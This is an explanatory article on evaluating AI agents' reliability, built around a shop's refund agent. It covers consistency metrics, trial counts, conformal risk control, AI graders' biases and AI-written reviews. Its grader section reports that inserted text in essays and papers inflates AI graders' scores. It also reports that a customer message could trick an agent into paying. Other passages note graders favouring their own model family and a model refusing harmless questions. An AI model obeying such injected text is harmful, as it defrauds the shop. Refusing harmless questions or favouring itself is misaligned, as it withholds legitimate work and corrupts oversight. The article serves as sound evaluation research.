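| GPT-5.2 | Airline | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | Airline | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Airline | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Airline | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
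| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5 is the most reliable of these models on airline tasks and the least reliable on GAIA, so a shop cannot assume that a reliability score for one kind of work applies to another.

### Objections to the metrics

Whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how one measures progress. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on airline tasks rose by 19 points and reliability by only 0.08. But reliability had less room to rise, and the proportional gains were similar: GPT-5.5 cut the failure rate by 48% and the distance from perfect reliability by 42%. The GPT-5.2 scores appear to come from a version without extra reasoning, so part of both gains may come from that setting. The lag is clearer on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable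 than their predecessors.

A bad agent can also get a high reliability score, so the score should be read alongside accuracy. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent, and one that already gets most tasks wrong when its tools work has little accuracy to lose when they break. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that 2024 model 0.76 for outcome consistency, 0.98 for robustness and 0.70 overall, although the model fails about four tasks in five.

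Rabanser and colleagues meant the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it. An agent that was right 79.5% of the time and reported 79.5% confidence on every task would get a Brier score of 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5, even though its confidence would not help identify its mistakes. An agent with 60.3% accuracy that reported 60.3% confidence every time would get 0.76, which is better than GPT-5.2's score. Much of the improvement in "predictability" between the two models could therefore come from higher accuracy. Discrimination, which rose from 0.57 to 0.72, is more informative for a shop that wants to know which refunds to check.

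Five runs per task is also a small number. A task that the agent passes half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but five runs cannot split evenly, and such a task scores 0.2 on average. Four readers spotted a worse problem in the first version of the metric, which gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task that the agent passes four times in five. Average outcome consistency on the tracker now ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

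A more basic objection is that reliability will come without separate effort as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, accept this in principle. But they argue that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own results reaches perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to follow it because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

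Some users do not want consistency. A brainstorming tool, for example, is of little use if it offers the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out any metric that conflicts with the agent's job. A refund agent needs nearly all the metrics, though the shop may not care about the order in which the agent looks things up.

### Long tasks and easy questions

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured this with 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, which they sorted by how long a person would need. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, average success on a single attempt changed as follows:

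| Time a person would need | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that take a person an hour take an agent only a few steps. Results on short tasks also predicted results on long ones poorly. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both passed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama passed 54.5% of the longest and Qwen passed 34.3%.

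Eight of the ten models in Khanal and colleagues' study passed more tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours than they would if each step had its own independent chance of failure. Khanal and colleagues calculate the expected rate by treating such a task as four short tasks in a row, so a model that passes 75% of short tasks should pass 0.75^4, or 32%, of the longer ones. The results mostly contradict their conclusion that success falls faster than independent failures would predict. Success does clearly fall as tasks get longer, but this matters more for an agent that investigates a disputed delivery over several days than for one that settles a simple refund in a minute.

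Current models still make mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The paper's strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The team estimated it from six attempts at each question.

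GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% of single answers correct and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single answers but 29.4 points behind on families, partly because it refused some harmless questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Models fail more often on the exam than in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the team did not test them on repeated attempts. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. This may be the most useful result for the shop, because a refund agent that judges photographs of damaged goods needs a separate test on photographs.

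### How many trials a promise takes

Suppose the shop wants evidence that its agent decides fewer than 1 request in 1,000 wrongly. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean result could come from a good agent or from luck. To claim 95% confidence, the shop needs enough trials that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

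0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The shop therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate. If the shop is willing to accept one failure, it has to count the chance of exactly one failure as luck too:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

This takes about 4,740 trials. The same calculations give the following numbers for other limits:

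| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Monthly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | about 950 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | $200 |

The shop receives 2,995 requests in about nine days, so it has plenty of old requests to test with but few confirmed answers. If staff need five minutes to confirm each answer, preparing the test takes about 250 hours. One wrong entry in the answer key can also make a perfect agent fail, so faulty tasks are a bigger problem here than on a benchmark where the best score is 80%. To demonstrate the 99.999% accuracy at the top of the Princeton researchers' range, the shop would need about 300,000 trials without an error, which is equivalent to all its requests over 30 months.

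An agent has to fail far less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. One that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 74% chance, which rises to 92% if the test has 4,740 trials and allows one failure.

The shop must choose the test in advance. A vendor whose agent fails once in the first 2,995 trials may ask to continue to 4,740, where one failure is allowed. If the shop always agrees, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that figure.

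Telling a good agent from a bad one takes far less work than proving that an agent is excellent. In the lemons example, the good refund agent had an error rate of 0.5% and the bad one had an error rate of 3%. If the shop tests each on 300 requests and accepts any agent that makes four or fewer mistakes, the good agent passes about 98% of the time and the bad one about 5%. Preparing that test takes 25 hours, and choosing the good agent saves $50,000 a month in wrong refunds.

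### How the promise fails

The calculation assumes that test requests come from the same mix as real ones. Suppose an agent mishandles 0.05% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests with photographs. If 1% of the test requests include photographs, its failure rate on the test is about 0.1%. If the shop then sells a faulty batch of sofas and photographs arrive with 10% of requests, the failure rate rises to about 0.55% and the monthly loss rises from $2,000 to $10,900, although the agent has not changed. A random sample of recent requests reduces this risk, and separate tests for unusual kinds of request show where the agent is weak.

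Trials must also be independent. A tester who runs 599 requests five times each has 2,995 results, but if the agent always decides a given request the same way, the repeats add no information. The tester then has only 599 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200 but not 1 in 1,000. Rewording requests adds more information than repeating them. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants.

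Failures can cluster in real use too. If one customer finds a sentence that tricks the agent into paying and posts it online, hundreds of others may use it in the same week. Different models can also fail together. In one of the exam's families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though they came from three competing companies.

Model updates can also make a test result out of date. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a shop whose agent requested the old model would have got the new one. Settings also affect reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at its low reasoning setting, so a vendor that lowered the setting to save money could sell a much less reliable agent under the same model name.

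Updates often help. Claude Fable's family pass^4 rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. But an update can raise the average without fixing old mistakes. Toloka reports that when a model always failed a task, the failure persisted after an upgrade 93% to 99% of the time. The shop should keep a list of requests its agent has mishandled and rerun them after each update.

The list will not reveal new kinds of mistake, so the shop also needs to check a random sample of live decisions. If an update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, a check of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At the old rate, it would find one about a quarter of the time, so a single mistake is a reason to check more decisions before blaming the update. Monthly samples would catch a bad update sooner than the quarterly retests that some certificates require, and could supply the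 figures for a contract that pays out when performance drops below an agreed level.

### Controlling risk while the agent works

After a test before launch, the shop can use the agent or reject it. The shop can also let the agent handle the requests the agent is confident about and send the rest to staff. Conformal risk control, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets the confidence threshold so that the expected loss stays below a chosen limit.

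The agent gives each decision a confidence score and acts alone only if the score is above a threshold, λ. A request counts as a loss of 1 if the agent acts alone and gets it wrong, and as 0 otherwise. Raising λ sends more requests to staff, so it can only reduce the agent's losses. The shop then takes *n* past requests with known answers and chooses the smallest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × R(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

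R(λ) is the average loss on the past requests at that threshold, *B* is the largest loss that one request can cause (here 1), and α is the limit the shop has chosen. The second term is a safety margin in case the next request causes the largest possible loss. If the assumptions hold, the expected loss on the next request is at most α.

With losses of 0 or 1, the rule becomes (mistakes + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. Suppose the shop has 2,000 past requests and will accept wrong automatic decisions on 0.5% of all requests, which would cost $10,000 a month. It can lower the threshold as long as the agent would have made at most nine mistakes on its own in those past requests, because 10/2,001 is just under 0.5%.

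For a limit of 0.1%, conformal risk control needs only 999 past requests without a mistake, compared with 2,995 trials without a mistake in the earlier test. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average loss over many possible samples of past requests, so a shop that draws an unusually easy sample by chance could set its threshold too low and exceed the limit all month. The earlier test limits the chance of being misled in this way to 5%.

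The limit also applies to all requests combined, so an agent that handles only half of them alone could get 1% of its own decisions wrong and still meet a 0.5% limit. It could also get most photograph requests wrong if they were rare enough.

The method works with any confidence score, but a poor score means sending more requests to staff. If an agent gets 3% of requests wrong and its confidence is no better than guessing, the shop would have to send about five-sixths of its requests to staff to bring wrong automatic decisions down to 0.5% of all requests. Discrimination therefore matters more to the shop than the overall reliability score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost equally accurate on the airline tasks, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for discrimination and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.52, where 0.5 is the score for guessing.

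The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and future requests together would make no statistical difference. A batch of faulty sofas, a model update or a new kind of fraud breaks this assumption. The formula can't detect such changes, so the shop has to keep checking a random sample of decisions, including ones the agent made with high confidence, and reset the threshold using recent requests whenever the model or the customers change.

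## AI models as graders of other AI systems

Staff would need more than 800 hours a month to check the agent's live decisions on the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, at five minutes each. The shop might instead use an AI grader, a language model that scores or compares the output of AI systems. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". If each conversation plus the refund policy comes to 3,000 tokens, the grader has to read 30 million tokens a month. At the April 2026 prices that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) list in *Reliability without Validity*, that costs about $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $23 with GPT-5.4-mini.

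At that price the shop can check every request instead of a sample. A grader can also read what the agent told the customer, so it might catch a false promise of a refund that a program comparing databases would miss.

### From rubric to score

The tester gives the grader a rubric (a list of written criteria), the output to grade, and any evidence it needs, such as the delivery record. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe three formats:

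- In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two agents' responses to the same request and picks the better one.
- In direct assessment, it gives one response a score, such as 3 out of 4.
- In rubric-based grading, it answers yes or no for each criterion, such as "The agent checked the delivery record before paying".

Software then combines the verdicts. With a rubric, it adds points for each criterion the response meets and subtracts points for each listed mistake the response makes. With pairwise comparison, it calculates how often each agent wins. Pombal and colleagues run every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and record a tie if the two runs produce different winners.

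### Agreement with people

The use of AI models to grade other AI systems spread after Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, in 2023. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), they found that strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI graders, which matched people's choices on MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time.

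Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The 21 graders scored only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap between percentage agreement and kappa to chance, but if a third of verdicts would match by chance, 85% agreement should still give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages exclude comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them, so the graders may be poor at recognising when two answers are equally good.

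A grader's results on one kind of work are also a poor guide to its results on another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were within a point of each other on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude matched the answer key 96% of the time and Llama 66%. Checking refunds against a policy is more like the work in JudgeBench than like rating chat.

Perfect agreement with human experts is too high a standard for an AI grader, because experts also disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that on three scoring tasks, AI graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with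 each other.

AI graders did worse in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and AI graders compare clinical AI tools' answers to real clinical questions. The AI graders generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

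### Order of presentation

An AI grader's choice between two answers often depends on which one it sees first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The people's videos won 55.6% of the time when they came first and 20.2% when they came second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, so repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed the problem.

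Norman and colleagues showed grader models each MT-Bench pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs. Order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which it gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed. In 794 of them, it picked whichever summary came second.

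Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI graders compare pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt. The graders usually favoured the summary next to the original article in the prompt, which was the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. When the team let graders answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion separately, order changed the verdict 44% to 65% less often.

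Comparing each pair of responses in both orders and treating conflicting verdicts as ties removes the advantage of position, but discards information about those pairs. Grading one response at a time avoids position effects between responses, although *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order of the criteria and score options in a rubric can also affect grades.

### Length

When Zarei and colleagues first compared summaries, without controlling for length, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts.

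*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by adding filler to some answers and cutting useful content from others. Three of the five graders favoured the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the answers without filler. All five usually detected when an answer had lost useful content.

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders, and suggest that newer models are largely free of the bias. But one of the 21 was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that favoured longer summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study, as did every other grader tested there. The different results therefore probably come from the tasks or the way the studies measured the bias. A shop can check its own grader by adding a polite but empty paragraph to some of the agent's replies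 and grading them again.

### Preference for related models

A grader may favour its own output or that of models from the same family. This bias is hard to measure because the answers it rates highly may simply be good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by comparing how different graders scored the same answers. The study used four families of older downloadable models and gave an answer one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The Yi grader gave answers from the Yi family 0.497 points on average, which looks neutral, but the other three graders gave the same answers only 0.421. Yi answers therefore gained 0.076 points from having a related grader. The average gain across the four families was 0.067 points.

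Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Text from a grader's own model family was more predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability shrank the effect by 61%, though this does not prove familiarity caused it.

Clear criteria do not remove graders' bias toward their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked graders whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passed if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written the program. Some of this gap may arise because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so these ratios compare small error rates. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 favored itself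 by more than 4 points out of 100.

Not every grader has this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of it in three leading models, and the Llama graders in Pombal and colleagues' study did not favour their own family on HealthBench. The shop should still ask which model graded the vendor's agent. If a related grader wrongly approves an extra 1% of the agent's decisions, the shop misses 100 more mistakes a month, worth $20,000.

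### Text that sways the grader

An AI grader reads its instructions and the work it is grading as one stream of text, so a sentence in the work can act as an instruction. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this by inserting such sentences into school essays, which raised grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. The grading prompt had no defences, and the paper suggests telling the grader to ignore commands inside an essay. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that inserted text also raised AI reviewers' scores for weak research papers, by amounts that varied widely between models and conferences.

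An AI grader for a refund agent reads text from both the agent and the customer. A customer's message that tricks the agent into paying may therefore also trick the grader into approving the payment, especially if the two use the same model.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the shop knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct the overall result. Sensitivity is the share of correct decisions that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong decisions that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests:

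true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 76% of an agent's decisions, the true pass rate is (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.7, or 80%. Out of 100 decisions, of which 80 are right, the grader would pass 72 of the right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 76.

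The correction matters more for a good agent. If an agent is right 97% of the time, the same grader passes only 87.9% of its decisions. A shop that used this figure uncorrected would expect to lose $242,000 a month instead of $60,000. But small errors in the correction also matter more. If the grader's sensitivity is really 0.91 and the shop uses 0.90, the formula gives a corrected pass rate of 98.4%, which cuts the apparent error rate almost in half.

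An inaccurate grader can still help the shop notice changes in the agent's pass rate, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. With the figures above, a 7-point fall in the observed pass rate means a 10-point fall in the true one. Updates can change a grader as well as an agent, so the shop should regularly have the grader regrade a fixed set of old decisions.

### Combining machine grades with human labels

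The shop can learn its grader's error rates only by having people label some decisions. In 2023 Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a way to make the most of those labels, called prediction-powered inference. Staff label a random sample, the AI grader grades every decision, and the estimated pass rate is

human pass rate on the sample + λ × (machine pass rate on all decisions − machine pass rate on the sample)

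Suppose λ is 1 and staff pass 84% of the sample. The grader passes 79% of the same sample but only 76% of all decisions, which suggests that the sample was easier than usual. The formula subtracts this 3-point difference, lowering the estimate from 84% to 81%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average even if the grader is biased. The bias affects both of the grader's pass rates equally, so it cancels out.

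The value of λ sets how much the machine grades count, and testers can choose it to make the result as precise as possible. The table assumes the same grader, an agent that is right 80% of the time, 10,000 machine grades and, except in the first row, 200 human labels.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades alone | 76% | 75.2% to 76.8% |
| Human labels alone | 80% | 74.5% to 85.5% |
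| Correction formula | 80% | 73.5% to 86.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 80% | 75.2% to 84.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.6) | 80% | 75.8% to 84.2% |

Machine grades alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the right answer. The correction formula does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. On an easier benchmark, one grader was accurate enough for the formula to do better than human labels alone.

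With the best λ, the 200 labels are as informative as about 345 labels without a grader. For an agent that is right 97% of the time, the same grader makes them equivalent to only about 230, because most of the decisions it marks wrong are correct. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.9 would make them equivalent to about 550. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a grader no more capable than the system it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed.

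### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same mix of decisions that the shop wants to measure. Suppose staff label a sample in a month when the agent's accuracy is 80%, and the next month it drops to 60%. The grader now passes 62% of decisions. With λ at 1 and the old labels, the method estimates accuracy at 66%. The correction formula still gives 60%, because it depends only on the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

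An AI grader's errors can also change how agents rank, especially when a tester uses the same error rates for different agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. The correction formula, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and making weaker claims when these are low or differ between models.

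The usual formula for the interval also becomes unreliable when mistakes are rare. If an agent gets 0.5% of requests wrong, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. As in a test before launch, the shop must also choose the sample size in advance, because the interval is valid only for that size, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Otherwise it needs a method designed for repeated checking, such as those *CELEUS* (2026) describes.

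### Panels, outside graders and code

A panel of graders that vote seems safer than a single grader, but the members often make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine graders from seven model families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much the panel added, Kohli used a standard formula:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

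Here *k* is the number of graders and *φ* is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right only 91% of the time.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On two similar sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice if the tester doesn't know which grader is best, but a few hundred human labels could identify a good grader and save the cost of running the others. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families also reduced self-preference but didn't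 eliminate it.

A single grader from a different developer is a cheaper way to avoid self-preference, but its judgement may not be independent and it may be less accurate. The shop should compare both candidates' grades with its staff's labels before choosing.

Programs should usually do the checks they can do, because they give the same answer every time, whatever the order, length or persuasiveness of the text. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, AI graders correctly judged whether code would pass a test between 46% and 97% of the time, while running the test would have settled the question. Programs can also have faults, as the audits of benchmarks showed, and they cannot easily determine whether a message misleads a customer. The shop could use a program to check the amount, the account and the return deadline, and an AI grader to check the conversation.

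Staff can then focus on the decisions the grader fails. Suppose the agent gets 300 of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and the grader passes 90% of correct decisions and fails 80% of mistakes (the same sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8). It fails 1,210 decisions, of which 240 are real mistakes. Staff can review all 1,210 in about 100 hours, whereas reviewing a random sample for the same time would find only about 36 mistakes. The grader still passes the other 60 mistakes, worth $12,000, so staff still need to check some decisions at random.

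## AI-written reviews and reputation scores

An AI grader can check decisions that the shop's agent has already made. Before the shop buys an agent, it has no decisions to check, but it can read, for free, reviews from shops that already use one. Review sites often use these reviews to compute a rating, called a reputation score.

### What makes a score informative

A simple score counts each review as good or bad:

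score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary good review and one imaginary bad one to every service's record. A service with no reviews therefore scores 0.50, and a single good review raises that only to 0.67. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any reviews come in, the score equals the chance that the next customer will be satisfied.

This works only if reviewers have used the service and report honestly, and if bad sellers and dishonest reviewers can't easily replace their identities. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail.

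| Service | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre service | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| The same service with 100 fake good reviews | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Good rival | 90 | 10 | 0.89 |
| The same rival with 20 fake bad reviews | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Bad service | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |
| The same bad service under a new name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Attacking a good rival takes far fewer fake reviews than promoting a mediocre service, and changing names takes none. A site could remove the reward for a new name by starting newcomers with one imaginary good review and nine imaginary bad ones, for a score of 0.10. But an honest newcomer would then need 26 good reviews in a row, instead of two, to reach 0.75.

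Honest reviews can also give a worse agent a higher score. Suppose 3,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly refund requests should be refused, and customers leave a good rating whenever they get their money. An agent that decides every request correctly scores 0.70, while one that pays everybody scores almost 1.00 and costs the shop $600,000 a month. The shop should look for reviews by other shops, preferably shops that checked their agent's decisions.

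### How many reviews AI writes

Most counts of AI-written reviews depend on detection software, which makes mistakes. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera products. It flagged about 1.5% of the Yelp reviews and 3% of the Amazon reviews from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which must have been false alarms. By mid-2023 the rates were about 2.3% and 6%. The increase suggests that AI wrote or helped write roughly 1% of the Yelp reviews and 3% of the Amazon reviews posted around then.

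*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) later gave a similar figure for Amazon, based on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products. Spero runs Pangram, which sells the detector used in the count. Of the reviews the detector flagged, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. Knight and colleagues had found similar star ratings in both groups, so it is unclear whether AI-written reviews are unusually positive.

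Estimates for all fake reviews, including those that people write, are higher and vary widely. McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025) describes a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services, which classed more than 10 million (14%) as fake and more than 2 million as at least partly AI-written. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) quotes 30% for online reviews in general, and *Fake and misleading reviews*, a press release from the UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, quotes "up to 50%". Because these estimates differ so much, a shop cannot correct for fake reviews by discounting every score by a standard amount.

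*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studies AI's effect on reviews without using detectors. It examines 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses, focusing on the weeks before and after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. If people use AI to fake reviews, better or cheaper AI should change the reviews that are easiest to fake. The paper therefore compares unverified reviews with verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience.

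After these dates, the one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for most of the change and price cuts for little. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses used AI to attack competitors. Another possibility they acknowledge is that Trustpilot's filters, which remove about 6% of reviews as fake, catch self-praise more often than attacks. A third is that the new models helped unhappy customers write up real complaints.

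The effect is small. Trustpilot received about 8,000 unverified reviews a day in the weeks studied, so if the change applied equally to all of them, it would add about 27 one-star reviews a day across the site. But the method detects only the immediate response to each new model, so it would miss a business that had been faking reviews at a steady rate.

### Telling AI-written reviews from human ones

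People cannot reliably recognise AI-written reviews. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, with instructions to include slang and occasional typos. They showed all 50 to 288 British adults, who classified them correctly as human or AI-written 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Participants recognised 35.8% of the AI-written reviews and mistook 34.2% of the human ones for AI-written.

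With error rates like these, removing the reviews that look suspicious to readers barely reduces the share of fakes. If 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, readers will flag about 36 fakes and 308 real reviews. Fakes then make up about 10% of both the flagged reviews and the rest.

Participants were better at spotting AI-written praise than AI-written complaints because they distrusted glowing reviews. This may give businesses another reason to post fake complaints about rivals instead of fake praise for themselves.

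Seven language models did no better on the same reviews, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. They caught only about 9% of the AI-written reviews on average, and Grok-3 classed every review as human-written. The models date from early 2025 and had only a simple prompt, so newer models or purpose-built detectors may do better.

When AI-written reviews are rare, many of the reviews a good detector flags are false alarms. Suppose AI wrote 30 of 1,000 reviews. A detector catches all 30 but also flags 2% of the human-written ones, which is the upper end of the false-alarm rate ZeroGPT advertises. It flags about 49 reviews in total, including about 19 written by people.

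### Invented experiences and AI-worded ones

An AI detector cannot determine whether a reviewer used the product. It would flag a real complaint that a shop owner dictated and ChatGPT tidied up, but it would pass a fake positive review that a vendor paid someone to write without AI.

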